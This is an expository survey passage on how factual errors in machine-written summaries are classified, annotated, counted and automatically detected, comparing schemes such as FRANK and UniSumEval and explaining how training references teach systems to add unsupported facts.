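For DiaSumFact, Zhu and colleagues combined FRANK's types with the two-label approach. Their types are entity, predicate, circumstance, coreference and link errors, plus "others". They also label errors of the first three types as intrinsic or extrinsic. In the airport dialogue, "Vanessa is waiting at the airport" is an intrinsic entity error, and "Lucas is waiting at the train station" is an extrinsic circumstance error. Entity errors in this scheme include both misplaced and invented participants, which the second label distinguishes.

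Zhu and colleagues do not give coreference and link errors a second label. They do not explain why, but their origin test suits these errors poorly. A word such as "they" or "because" occurs in most dialogues, so its presence in the source is weak evidence of how the error arose.

### UniSumEval's four labels

The labels in UniSumEval come from research on chatbots, not on summaries. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, wanted to classify errors in answers that ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models gave to questions requiring knowledge. Such answers have no source document, so annotators compared them with evidence from the web. The scheme builds on earlier ones, including FRANK, and has six types, illustrated with claims about the footballer Lionel Messi:

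- *Entity*: one entity is wrong, and changing it makes the sentence correct. An answer gives the wrong day for Messi's birth.
- *Relation*: a verb, preposition or adjective is wrong. Messi "acquired" the club PSG, when the club acquired him.
- *Sentence*: the whole statement contradicts the evidence, and edits to single phrases cannot repair it. Messi was never captain of Argentina.
- *Invented*: the statement concerns something that does not exist, such as Messi's "famous airplane kick".
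- *Subjective*: the statement is an opinion. Messi is the best player in the world.
- *Unverifiable*: the statement is factual, but the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. Messi likes to sing to his family.

Errors of the first three types contradict world knowledge. Some of the types also indicate how to repair an answer. A small edit usually fixes an entity or relation error, but an editor should remove an invented or unverifiable claim.

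Lee and colleagues adapted this scheme to summaries by replacing the web with the source document. The three contradictory types became their intrinsic errors. The other three appear to have merged into the single extrinsic type, out-of-article error. Their examples all concern the historic Jefferson Library, which stands inside a park and has ornate interiors:

| Label | Class | When it applies | Example |
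| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-article error | Extrinsic | The source cannot confirm a fact, opinion or bias in the sentence | The Jefferson Library was the first library to offer online book lending services. |
| Entity error | Intrinsic | A name, number, main subject or other entity is wrong | The Jefferson School houses a vast collection of rare books. |
| Relation error | Intrinsic | A verb, preposition or adjective misstates how entities are related | The Jefferson Library is located beside a park. |
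| Sentence error | Intrinsic | The whole sentence contradicts the source and needs major revision or removal | The Jefferson Library is a modern structure with minimalist architecture. |

Annotators can choose more than one label for a sentence. Lee and colleagues wanted a task that ordinary annotators could manage, and they cut an earlier list of nine error types to five in the prompt for the LLM that assisted the annotators. This removed the separate labels for circumstances, pronouns and links between statements. A wrong date is therefore an entity error, and "beside a park", which FRANK would treat as a wrong circumstance of place, is a relation error.

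Replacing the web with a source document also changed what the labels mean. Mishra and colleagues would label "The museum is in Oslo, the capital of Sweden" an entity error, because the web contradicts it and changing "Sweden" to "Norway" corrects it. Lee and colleagues would label it an out-of-article error, because the museum story doesn't mention a country.

The boundary between relation and sentence errors is unclear in both schemes. Small edits are not supposed to be able to fix the claim that Messi was never captain of Argentina, but deleting "never" does. Changing "modern" to "historic" and "minimalist" to "ornate" would fix the Jefferson example. Wrong adjectives also count as relation errors, so an annotator could reasonably choose that label instead. An invented sentence such as "The Lantern Museum escaped the storm and will open as usual on Monday" is a better example of a sentence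 error, because correcting it would mean replacing almost all of it.

### When extrinsic errors have only one label

UniSumEval divides intrinsic errors by the faulty part but leaves extrinsic errors undivided. All of these sentences about the museum would receive the same label:

- "The builder Ola Lund will repair the roof." The source mentions no such person.
- "Anna Berg founded the museum." She and the museum are in the source, but this relation between them is not.
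- "Visitors can already book tickets for next year's exhibition of Viking ships." The whole statement is new.
- "The Lantern Museum is the finest in Oslo." This is an opinion.

Tang and colleagues would class Lund as an extrinsic noun-phrase error and Berg's supposed role as an extrinsic predicate error. A program that searches the source for every name in the summary will catch the first error but miss the second, because all the names in the claim about Berg appear in the source.

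The single label also affects comparisons between systems. In UniSumEval, "entity error" means an *intrinsic* entity error, and annotators would count invented people, dates and amounts as out-of-article errors. A system could therefore invent many of these and still score well on entity errors. The published labels also don't show whether a system that misstates relations in the source tends to invent relations as well.

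Later evaluations of LLM summaries use the same four labels. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) gives them nearly the same definitions in its instructions for checking summary sentences. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) applies them to summaries of books, where 95% of the errors were extrinsic, so the detailed labels cover only the remaining 5%.

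### How the schemes correspond

The table below matches the schemes' error types by which part of the statement is wrong. "Both" means that a scheme divides the error type into intrinsic and extrinsic errors, and an asterisk marks where the mapping fails. Some entries are inferred from the schemes' definitions, because no scheme discusses every case.

| What is wrong | Pagnoni and colleagues (FRANK) | Goyal and Durrett | Tang and colleagues (AggreFact) | Zhu and colleagues (DiaSumFact) | Lee and colleagues (UniSumEval) |
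| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A name or other participant | Entity error* | Entity-related or noun-phrase-related (both) | Noun phrase (both) | Entity error (both) | Entity error if intrinsic, out-of-article if extrinsic |
| The roles of the right participants | Entity error | Event-related* | Noun phrase, or predicate if the label comes from Goyal and Durrett* | Entity error | Relation error* |
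| The relation | Predicate error* | Event-related (both) | Predicate (both) | Predicate error (both) | Relation error if intrinsic, out-of-article if extrinsic |
| The time or place | Circumstance error* | Entity-related for dates and names (both) | Noun phrase (both) | Circumstance error (both) | Entity or relation error if intrinsic*, out-of-article if extrinsic |
| The whole sentence | No separate type | "Other", but only for garbled text* | Entire sentence (both) | No separate type | Sentence error if intrinsic, out-of-article if extrinsic |
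| A pronoun or reference | Coreference error | No separate type | No class, but FRANK's labels become intrinsic noun phrase* | Coreference error | No separate type |
| A link between statements | Discourse link error | No separate type | No class, but FRANK's labels become intrinsic predicate* | Link error | No separate type |
| Nothing in particular: the information is new | Out-of-article error* | Extrinsic form of any part | Extrinsic form of any part | Extrinsic entity, predicate or circumstance error | Out-of-article error |

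The asterisks in FRANK's column all mark labels that leave out information. The entity, predicate and circumstance labels don't show whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic, and the out-of-article label doesn't show which part of a statement is wrong. These details can't be worked out from the label alone, so someone has to reread the summary.

Error schemes also differ in how they classify swapped roles. Mishra and colleagues treat Messi "acquiring" his club as a relation error, and Lee and colleagues use the same category. Pagnoni and colleagues would call it an entity error. One study may therefore report many relation errors and another many entity errors even if the systems made the same mistakes.

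The entries for whole sentences also differ more than they appear to. Tang and colleagues moved Goyal and Durrett's "other" errors into their entire-sentence class, so it includes ungrammatical and repetitive text. In UniSumEval, a sentence labelled with a sentence error can be fluent.

### Links, qualifiers and scope

A summary can get every participant and relation right but still link two statements wrongly. In "The café will stay open because the city council will pay for the repairs", both halves are faithful to the museum story, but the causal link between them is unsupported. Zhu and colleagues give a similar example for the airport dialogue. In the summary, Vanessa decides to book a flight because students are returning from their holidays, but in the dialogue the returning students are the reason the other flights are full.

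Recent schemes classify such errors very differently. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, keep most of FRANK's types and count a reversed cause or order of events as a discourse link error. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, use a separate type, causal fabrication. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, mention confusion of causes and effects under "factual inference error", which concerns truth about the world rather than faithfulness to a source. Their types for conflict with a source are contradiction, baseless information and omission, which are not divided by entity or relation. *Where did you get that?* (2025) adapts FRANK to check summary statements against the passages cited for them. Its list contains no discourse errors, so a wrong link would presumably go under "others".

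LLMs also have trouble naming link errors. Bai and colleagues used LLMs to insert known errors into accurate text about news and encyclopaedia articles, then asked several LLMs to identify the type of error. GPT-4o correctly named 80% of the predicate errors but only 3% of the link errors, while GPT-5 named 64% and 17%. No general-purpose model named more than 27% of the link errors. Judging by the percentages, the sample probably contained only about 30 link errors, and a model that noticed a mistake but chose the wrong label got no credit. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But two smaller models that the team trained on similar artificial errors correctly labelled at least 87% of the link errors, so models can learn the category.

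Some errors come from merging separate statements. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY give the hypothetical example of a bank that expands its equities desk in London and opens a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt. A summary might report that the bank expanded both businesses in both cities. They call this "merging claims", while Bai and colleagues treat merged sentences as a kind of coreference error. Lux and colleagues found a real case in an article about a childcare worker named Schwab, whose employer was a "nationally-acclaimed" care provider. The summary described Schwab as the provider, an error that two of the three annotators missed.

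Dropped qualifiers are harder still, because the error is an omission. The museum's director said the work would take six months, so a summary that reads "The roof repairs will take six months" presents her estimate as a fact. Cutting words is usually harmless, because the shorter statement follows from the longer one. If a storm damaged the roof in March, then a storm damaged the roof. But the shorter statement may not follow when the missing words limited the claim, as "may", "preliminary" and "according to the director" do.

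In the FRANK typology, Pagnoni and colleagues list modality, which covers words such as "may", among the circumstances of a statement, so a dropped "may" should be a circumstance error. Bai and colleagues adopt the same typology but count such changes as predicate errors, as when a company that *forecast* growth becomes a company that *grew*. Pawar and colleagues have a separate type, "omission of qualifiers", for changes such as "may acquire" to "will acquire".

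Over-general claims fail in the same way. Pawar and colleagues give the example of a 12% rise in the use of digital advice tools among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region during one quarter. A summary that reports a 12% rise without those limits makes a much broader claim, which they label over-generalisation. In a related example from Bai and colleagues, a summary shortens "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". They count this as an entity error because the phrase now refers to a different quantity. In UniSumEval, an annotator could reasonably label either example an entity error or an out-of-article error.

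Pawar and colleagues label ten types of error, about half of which fall outside the usual grid of entities and relations, including unsupported inferences such as a comment that a figure indicates strong performance. The others are entity swaps, numerical errors, flipped negations, confused dates and fabricated details. None of the ten has a separate label for intrinsic or extrinsic. The list does not show how often each type occurs in ordinary summaries, because the researchers had an LLM write fictional financial texts designed to provoke particular errors. The errors in Bai and colleagues' work are also artificial.

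When an omission makes a summary unfaithful is also debatable, since summaries are meant to leave things out. Lux and colleagues describe an article in which a football manager's bottom-placed team "continue to fight for Barclays Premier League survival". In the summary, the team "fight for survival". Two annotators knew enough about football to supply the missing context and accepted the sentence. The third thought it could suggest that the fight was only beginning, or that it was for the club's existence. Xu and colleagues count omission as an error only in tasks that require a complete account of the source, which few summaries could give.

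*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in summaries of conversations. Its error types include omissions, distorted viewpoints, statements attributed to the wrong speaker and turns in the wrong order. LLM judges found faulty sentences much more reliably with these types than with prompts from earlier schemes. For most types, the judges check each sentence of the summary, but to find an omitted turn they have to go through the conversation, because no sentence in the summary contains the error.

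## How errors are labelled and counted

Before researchers can report that 15% of a system's sentences contain an intrinsic error, they have to choose a unit of text, find the units that the source does not support, label each error by type, merge the labels of several annotators and divide the count by a total. Two teams can follow these steps on the same summaries and publish quite different figures.

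### Choosing a unit

Suppose a system writes this summary of the museum story:

> The Lantern Museum in Oslo will close on Monday for roof repairs. Its founder, Anna Berg, will pay to mend the roof, which a storm damaged in March.

The second sentence has two errors. The story doesn't mention a founder, and the city council is paying. The error rate depends on what the annotator counts:

| Unit | Units checked | Unfaithful units | Rate |
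| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Atomic fact | 7 | 2 | 29% |

An atomic fact is a short statement that makes a single claim. The seven facts here are that the museum is in Oslo, that it will close on Monday, that it is closing for roof repairs, that Berg founded it, that she will pay, that a storm damaged the roof, and that this happened in March. An annotator who treats the storm and its date as one fact will find two errors in six facts, or 33%. *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), warns that the rules for splitting up a text determine the denominator, so results from different rules are not interchangeable.

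Annotators can also mark spans, but where a span begins and ends is a matter of judgement. One annotator might mark "founder" and "Anna Berg" separately, while another marks "Its founder, Anna Berg, will pay" as one span. Belikova and Rykov measured the effect on 154 texts that had each been marked by several people. They compared each person's spans with those chosen by most of the others, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of marked errors that are right) with recall (the share of real errors that were marked). The average was 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 when each shared character counted towards the score.

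The annotation format affects which errors are recorded and how many are counted. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) describe a source in which Philips sells over 250,000 units on Amazon, and the police investigate Philips and let it carry on. The summary claims that the police investigated Amazon after record sales and ordered it to cease operations. They count three errors: the claim of record sales, the wrong company and the order to cease operations. An annotator who can mark only names will find just the wrong company. If the annotator turns the summary into questions and answers, four of the six answers are wrong, because the supposed record affects two of them. Peisakhovsky and colleagues prefer to describe each error in a sentence of plain English, which is flexible but makes it harder to compare two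 annotators' lists.

### Finding errors, naming them and merging labels

For the FRANK benchmark, Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowdworkers label each sentence. The workers had passed a test on the scheme, but they still agreed less about the type of error (Fleiss' kappa of 0.39) than about whether a sentence was faithful (0.58). Agreement on type was lower even though it was calculated only on sentences that all three workers had judged unfaithful.

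*Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports a similar gap for spans. Two groups of annotators reached an F1 of 0.34 when spans only had to overlap, and 0.20 when the error types also had to match.

Annotators also miss errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues took summaries from DeFacto, a dataset of XSum summaries with human explanations of their errors, and had an LLM suggest further errors for expert review. This raised the number of confirmed errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had accepted as faithful, 128 contained errors. Counts by unaided annotators are therefore probably too low, which is one argument for giving annotators LLM assistance, as Lee and colleagues did for UniSumEval.

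The last decision before counting is how to combine several people's labels. Pagnoni and colleagues count a sentence as unfaithful if most annotators do, and leave out cases in which all three choose different categories. If one annotator labels the claim that Berg founded the museum an entity error, another labels it out-of-article, and the third accepts it, the claim is left out even though two of the three found an error. A rule like this makes the remaining labels cleaner, but the errors it removes are likely to be those on the boundary between types.

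### Error rate and error share

An error rate divides the errors of one type by all the units checked, while an error share divides them by all the errors. Take two invented systems, neither of which makes more than one error in a sentence:

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All errors | 200 | 40 |
| Intrinsic errors | 150 | 32 |
| Extrinsic errors | 50 | 8 |
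| Intrinsic error rate | 15% | 3.2% |
| Intrinsic error share | 75% | 80% |

System B makes 79% fewer intrinsic errors than System A and 84% fewer extrinsic ones. Intrinsic errors are a larger share of B's errors only because the reduction in extrinsic errors is slightly larger. B misreads its sources about a fifth as often as A, but someone who saw only the shares might conclude that it does so more often.

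The share of each error type also becomes less certain as systems improve, because there are fewer errors. With 40 errors, the 95% margin around B's 80% is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 for A. The five-point difference between them could easily be chance.

This matters because several of the main comparisons report shares. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* found no significant difference between the error distributions of open and proprietary LLMs, which would be possible even if one group made five times as many errors as the other. Tang and colleagues also report shares when they compare generations of older systems in AggreFact.

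Rates can mislead in a different way if summaries differ in length. Suppose A writes two-sentence summaries, B writes ten-sentence ones, and errors occur independently. The chance that a summary contains at least one error is then

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 36\% \text{ for A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\% \text{ for B.}$$

A's error rate per sentence is five times B's, but their error rates per summary are nearly equal. The per-summary rate is more useful to a reader who needs a wholly reliable summary, while the per-sentence rate is better for comparing how accurately the systems write.

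### What agreement scores show

Tang and colleagues list agreement scores for six of the nine datasets in AggreFact. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) does the same for four newer collections with longer documents: DiverSumm, LongEval, UniSumEval, and the legal and medical summaries of Ramprasad and colleagues. All the scores are kappas except UniSumEval's, which is Krippendorff's alpha.

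| Dataset | Annotators | Unit | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao'22 | Two authors, three graduate students | Entity | 0.81 |
| XSumFaith | Three trained annotators | Span | 0.80 |
| SummEval | Five crowdworkers, three authors | Summary | 0.70 |
| FRANK | Three crowdworkers | Sentence | 0.53 (0.58 in the original paper) |
| QAGS | Three crowdworkers | Sentence | 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.34 on XSum |
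| CLIFF | Two experts | Word | 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.35 on XSum |
| LongEval | Crowdworkers | Clause | 0.74 on stories, 0.53 on medical papers |
| UniSumEval | Crowdworkers | Sentence | 0.60 |
| DiverSumm | Three annotators | Sentence | 0.52 |
| Ramprasad and colleagues | Two lawyers, two doctors | Sentence | 0.17 on legal bills, 0.11 on medical papers |

These scores are a poor basis for ranking the datasets, because the annotators answered different questions about different units. For example, XSumFaith (the dataset of Maynez and colleagues) has two error labels, while FRANK has seven plus an "other". The lawyers and doctors agreed least of all, so expertise doesn't guarantee agreement.

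Part of the reason may be that errors were rare. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two annotators each flag 5 sentences out of 100 but have only one of them in common, they give the same label to 92 sentences, so $p_o = 0.92$. The agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is only 0.16. Kappa can therefore be low even when annotators nearly always agree that a sentence is fine. A low kappa is still a reason for caution about the errors they flag, since here they disagree on eight of the nine flagged sentences. This problem affects results for better systems more, because they make fewer errors.

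Even when kappa is high, another team with different instructions might label the same summaries differently, because kappa here measures only how consistently people who learned the same instructions apply them.

### The same summaries with different labels

Some of the datasets in AggreFact overlap, so their labels can be compared directly. When Tang and colleagues removed duplicates, they found 100 summaries that one dataset labelled consistent with the source and another did not. Of these conflicts, 98 were between FRANK and XSumFaith, and Tang and colleagues settled each one by their own judgement. FRANK has 1,000 XSum summaries, so the two teams disagreed about roughly a tenth of the summaries they shared, or more if they shared fewer than 1,000. FRANK's annotators found errors in 92% of those summaries, so a person who called every one unfaithful without reading it would have disagreed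 with FRANK less often, on only 8% of them.

The two datasets differ even more in the types of error they record. Tang and colleagues describe the distributions as dramatically different, mainly in extrinsic noun-phrase errors and intrinsic predicate errors. Some of this difference comes from their conversion rules rather than from the annotators, because the rules put FRANK's two most common error types on XSum, out-of-article and entity errors, in the same extrinsic class.

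The results for BART are more troubling because two teams had marked intrinsic and extrinsic errors directly. In Goyal and Durrett's labels for XSum, BART has more intrinsic errors, in both noun phrases and predicates. In CLIFF, a dataset by Cao and Wang, its errors are more often extrinsic noun-phrase errors. CLIFF has a separate label for world knowledge, which should, if anything, make its extrinsic class smaller. Sampling may explain some of the difference, since Goyal and Durrett labelled about 100 XSum summaries and CLIFF has 150 for each of its two systems. But when Tang and colleagues read through examples, they found several errors labelled intrinsic that they considered extrinsic, or the reverse.

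Whether BART's errors are mainly intrinsic or extrinsic depends here on who labelled its output. A difference between two systems is therefore hard to interpret unless the same annotators labelled both under the same rules. Merging datasets does not solve the problem. In *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) combined the labels of many datasets to train an error detector, but used only five broad error types because annotation standards vary so much that finer types might add noise. They labelled every extrinsic error an "addition error", whichever part of the sentence was wrong.

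### Detecting errors by type

Human annotation is slow, so researchers would like to count errors with software. But software that finds one class more reliably than the other will distort each class's share of the total. For example, if a system makes equal numbers of intrinsic and extrinsic errors, and a detector finds 90% of the extrinsic ones but only 50% of the intrinsic ones, 64% of the detected errors will be extrinsic.

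Tang and colleagues tested nine automatic checkers on summaries that contained only one type of error. The checkers work in various ways. SummaC-ZS uses a model that estimates whether one sentence implies another. It compares each summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the best match and averages the results. QAFactEval generates questions from the summary, answers them from the source and compares the answers. ChatGPT-ZS just asks ChatGPT whether the summary is consistent with the article. The table gives the recall of these three, meaning the percentage of faulty summaries each one flagged:

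| | SummaC-ZS | QAFactEval | ChatGPT-ZS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | |
| Intrinsic noun phrase | 66 | 56 | 56 |
| Intrinsic predicate | 72 | 52 | 45 |
| Extrinsic noun phrase | 82 | 79 | 63 |
| Extrinsic predicate | 72 | 64 | 53 |
| **XSum** | | | |
| Intrinsic noun phrase | 50 | 67 | 83 |
| Intrinsic predicate | 58 | 75 | 86 |
| Extrinsic noun phrase | 49 | 55 | 74 |
| Extrinsic predicate | 48 | 70 | 83 |

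Even among noun-phrase errors, whether intrinsic or extrinsic ones are easier to detect depends on the dataset. On CNN/DailyMail, all nine checkers found extrinsic errors more often than intrinsic ones, while on XSum, six of the eight checkers with results found intrinsic errors more often.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because about nine in ten of the summaries came from systems older than BART and the ChatGPT version dates from 2023 or earlier. Recall also ignores false alarms, so a checker that flags everything has a recall of 100%. ChatGPT-ZS did well on XSum partly because it flagged too many summaries. Its recall there was about 80%, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, was only 60% to 69%. It must therefore have wrongly flagged around half of the faithful summaries.

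Summaries from real systems differ in length, style and number of errors, all of which can affect a metric's score. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *BUMP*, removed these differences with minimal pairs. They asked people to introduce exactly one error into a CNN/DailyMail reference summary with the smallest possible edit, which produced 889 pairs. In the main task, with 693 pairs, they prescribed the type of error. They then checked how often each of twelve automatic metrics scored the edited version lower than the original, which would happen half the time by guessing.

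All twelve metrics did worse on intrinsic errors than on extrinsic ones in the main task. The gap was largest for BLEU, which counts runs of words that the summary shares with the article. It gave the lower score to 76% of the summaries with extrinsic errors but to only 52% of those with intrinsic errors. This fits the origin test used in *BUMP*, under which the wrong words in an intrinsic error already occur in the article. For the best metric, BARTScore, the figures were 93% and 92%. It measures the probability that a trained BART model assigns to the text, so words from the article can still lower the score when they are in the wrong place.

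Ma and colleagues also tested how well each metric separates faithful from unfaithful summaries of different articles. Most metrics again did worse on intrinsic errors, but three of the twelve did slightly better. BARTScore fell to fifth place, so a metric that is good at comparing two versions of one summary can still be of little use for judging whether a single summary contains an error.

*BUMP* also shows that people find the error types hard to apply. Annotators who were asked to write a particular type of error wrote a different type 16% of the time. One annotator, asked for an extrinsic predicate error, used the verb "pummeled", but the article contained that word, so Ma and colleagues relabelled the error as intrinsic.

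In a similar earlier experiment, *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one, two or three errors into reference summaries to compare errors in different parts of the sentence. ROUGE-1 scores on XSum fell as they added wrong entities but rose as they added other errors. ROUGE counts matching words, so the score barely changes if "increased" becomes "decreased", even though the meaning reverses.

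Tests with artificial errors, including those of Bai and colleagues, show which errors a checker can find, but summarisers may make different errors. Ma and colleagues found that BART assigned lower probability to summaries edited to contain such errors than to its own output.

### Which errors LLM judges miss

Zhong and Litman tested newer checkers, including LLMs, on long-document summaries. In the part of UniSumEval they used, annotators had found errors in 392 of 5,299 sentences. AlignScore, a specialised model that predates LLM judges, caught 42% of the out-of-article errors and 36% of the intrinsic ones (pooling the three intrinsic types). FineSurE, which prompts an LLM to explain its verdict and name the error type, caught 65% and 82%. It did better on both, but by a much wider margin on intrinsic errors.

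This recall came at a price. FineSurE flagged 1,129 sentences, about three-quarters of which the annotators considered faithful. Zhong and Litman also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller LLM trained for fact-checking, with a simpler yes-or-no question. These raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors, especially in summaries by proprietary LLMs. The pooled figures and error counts below follow from the percentages that Zhong and Litman report:

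| Summaries from | Out-of-article errors caught | Intrinsic errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older non-LLM systems | 64% of 82 | 61% of 98 |
| Open LLMs | 47% of 88 | 58% of 68 |
| Proprietary LLMs | 7% of 42 | 29% of 14 |

The judges found intrinsic and extrinsic errors about equally well in summaries from older systems. In summaries from proprietary LLMs, they missed nearly all the extrinsic errors, with a recall of 7% on 42 errors. These summaries had only 14 intrinsic errors, too few to estimate recall precisely.

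Peisakhovsky and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama-3-405B to list the errors in summaries, and the best achieved an F1 of 0.67. The models had particular trouble with additions that were true but absent from the source, because the information matched what they had learned in training. They also tended to report omissions as errors, despite instructions to check only the summary's content. If proprietary LLMs mostly add plausible or true material, an LLM judge with similar knowledge will tend not to flag it.

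Some of the errors that the LLM judges "missed" may also be debatable. One sentence by GPT-4 listed a story's themes, such as isolation and the ethical dilemmas of colonisation. The annotators labelled it out-of-article because the story never states its themes. All the LLM judges accepted it, and many readers probably would too.

Other detectors have the opposite weakness. The method in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) compares a model's internal representations of its output with those of the input. On RAGTruth, its recall was 76% for evident "baseless" information, which corresponds to extrinsic errors, but only 16% for evident conflicts with the source. If a system produced equal amounts of both, 83% of the faulty text this method detected would be baseless. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) also reports higher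 recall for baseless information in summaries, but in text generated from data tables, recall was higher for evident conflicts. Methods that look for mismatches with the input can more easily detect baseless text that an LLM judge may accept as reasonable.

Newer judges still find some types of error more reliably than others, though the available results use different categories. *LongNovel* (2026) tested judges on summaries of novels and counted an error as found only if the judge's reasoning identified the right problem. GPT-5.2-chat found 83% of number errors but only 36% of time errors. Both would usually be entity errors in UniSumEval, so a single recall figure for entity errors can hide a large difference. All these judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better.

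Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the error figures for a good summariser. In *Averaging Bias*, one person labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The best LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the benchmark, while Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of faithful sentences and 10% of unfaithful ones, and checks 1,000 sentences from each of two systems. It will flag 260 sentences from System A, which has 200 errors, and 132 from System B, which has 40. B will seem to make about half as many errors as A instead of a fifth. Because 96 of B's 132 flagged sentences are actually faithful, the breakdown of its errors by type will mostly reflect how the judge classifies false alarms.

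## Errors of older systems and the part played by their training summaries

In 2020 Maynez and colleagues used the same labels to count errors in four older systems' XSum summaries and in the reference summaries written by journalists. The references contained extrinsic errors more often than any system's summaries did. The systems had apparently learned from their training data to add unsupported facts, and later experiments that changed the training support this explanation. Apart from GPT-4, the systems in this section date from 2015 to 2020, so their error counts are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

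### Four systems and the journalists

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and collected summaries from these systems, all trained on XSum:

- *PTGEN* is the pointer-generator network, which can copy words from the article.
- *TConvS2S* is a convolutional network that also receives information about the article's topics.
- *TranS2S* is a Transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs, and starts its training from random weights.
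- *BertS2S* is the same Transformer, but starts from the weights of BERT, a model that Google had pretrained on general text.

They left out their fine-tuned GPT model because it did badly on automatic measures. This left 2,500 summaries, including the references. Three annotators, trained in two pilot rounds, marked and labelled the unsupported spans in each one. In the published figures, a summary has an error of a given type only if all three annotators gave that label to the same word.

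| Percentage of summaries | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either | Faithful or true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PTGEN | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| References | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not checked |

Requiring unanimity keeps these figures low. The annotators marked something in 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries, or 93%, but all three agreed on a word in only about 77%. Pagnoni and colleagues, who used majority vote, found errors in 92% of XSum summaries from the same four systems. The DeFacto dataset, introduced in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), gives similar proportions for XSum: 58.8% of its system summaries have extrinsic errors and 22.0% have intrinsic ones.

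The annotators then used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to decide whether each of the 1,869 unfaithful summaries was true. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic errors were false. Pretraining helped a little. Among summaries with extrinsic errors, all three annotators accepted about 10% of those from the pretrained BertS2S as true, compared with 3% of those from PTGEN.

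But they judged whole summaries, so a summary that correctly added "2016" but got the candidate's name wrong counted as false. The result therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten of the added facts were false.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled 2,838 individual names, dates and numbers in 800 XSum summaries by BART. The article supported 68% of them. Of the 862 extrinsic ones, about half (441) were true, and the other 421 were false or impossible to verify. In one example, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". BART had more pretraining than the four earlier systems, which probably accounts for some of the difference from "over 90%", but the change in what was counted matters too.

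The last row of the main table shows that the reference summaries had extrinsic errors about as often as the systems did, but intrinsic errors less than half as often. Some of the references' intrinsic errors were true statements that the article didn't support. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them, so a journalist who writes "President Obama" has combined the two without support from the article. The systems could have learned to make extrinsic errors by imitating the references, but imitation is a much weaker explanation for their intrinsic errors.

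### How a reference teaches a system to add facts

Reference divergence, where a reference summary contains information that its source document lacks, is common in XSum. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) checked the same 500 references and found an unsupported name or similar entity in 36% of them and an unsupported number in 18%.

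In the museum story, the system reads the article without its opening sentence and is trained to predict that sentence, which serves as the reference summary: "The Lantern Museum in Oslo will close on Monday for roof repairs." The word after "close on" is "Monday", so the loss there is $-\log P(\text{Monday})$. Training can reduce this loss only by making "Monday" more probable, although the rest of the article mentions no day.

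One example has little effect, but the system sees thousands like it. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the references about closures name a day that the article omits, and that the system names a day with probability $p$. Its average loss on this choice is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. The system therefore learns to name a day as often as the journalists do. It also has to choose one. If the article holds no clue and closures are spread evenly over the five weekdays, the lowest average loss comes from giving each weekday a probability of one fifth. The journalist knew which day it was. The system has learned only that a day belongs in the sentence, and will be right about one time in five.

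Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, explain why even a few unsupported facts in the reference summaries can have a large influence on a system. The loss has no upper limit, so a system that gave zero probability to any word in a reference would have an infinite loss. They read 300 headlines in Gigaword, a collection of news texts paired with headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. One headline about a Microsoft product ends with "Thursday", though the text gives no day. They argue that a model that learns to predict this word will also invent dates elsewhere.

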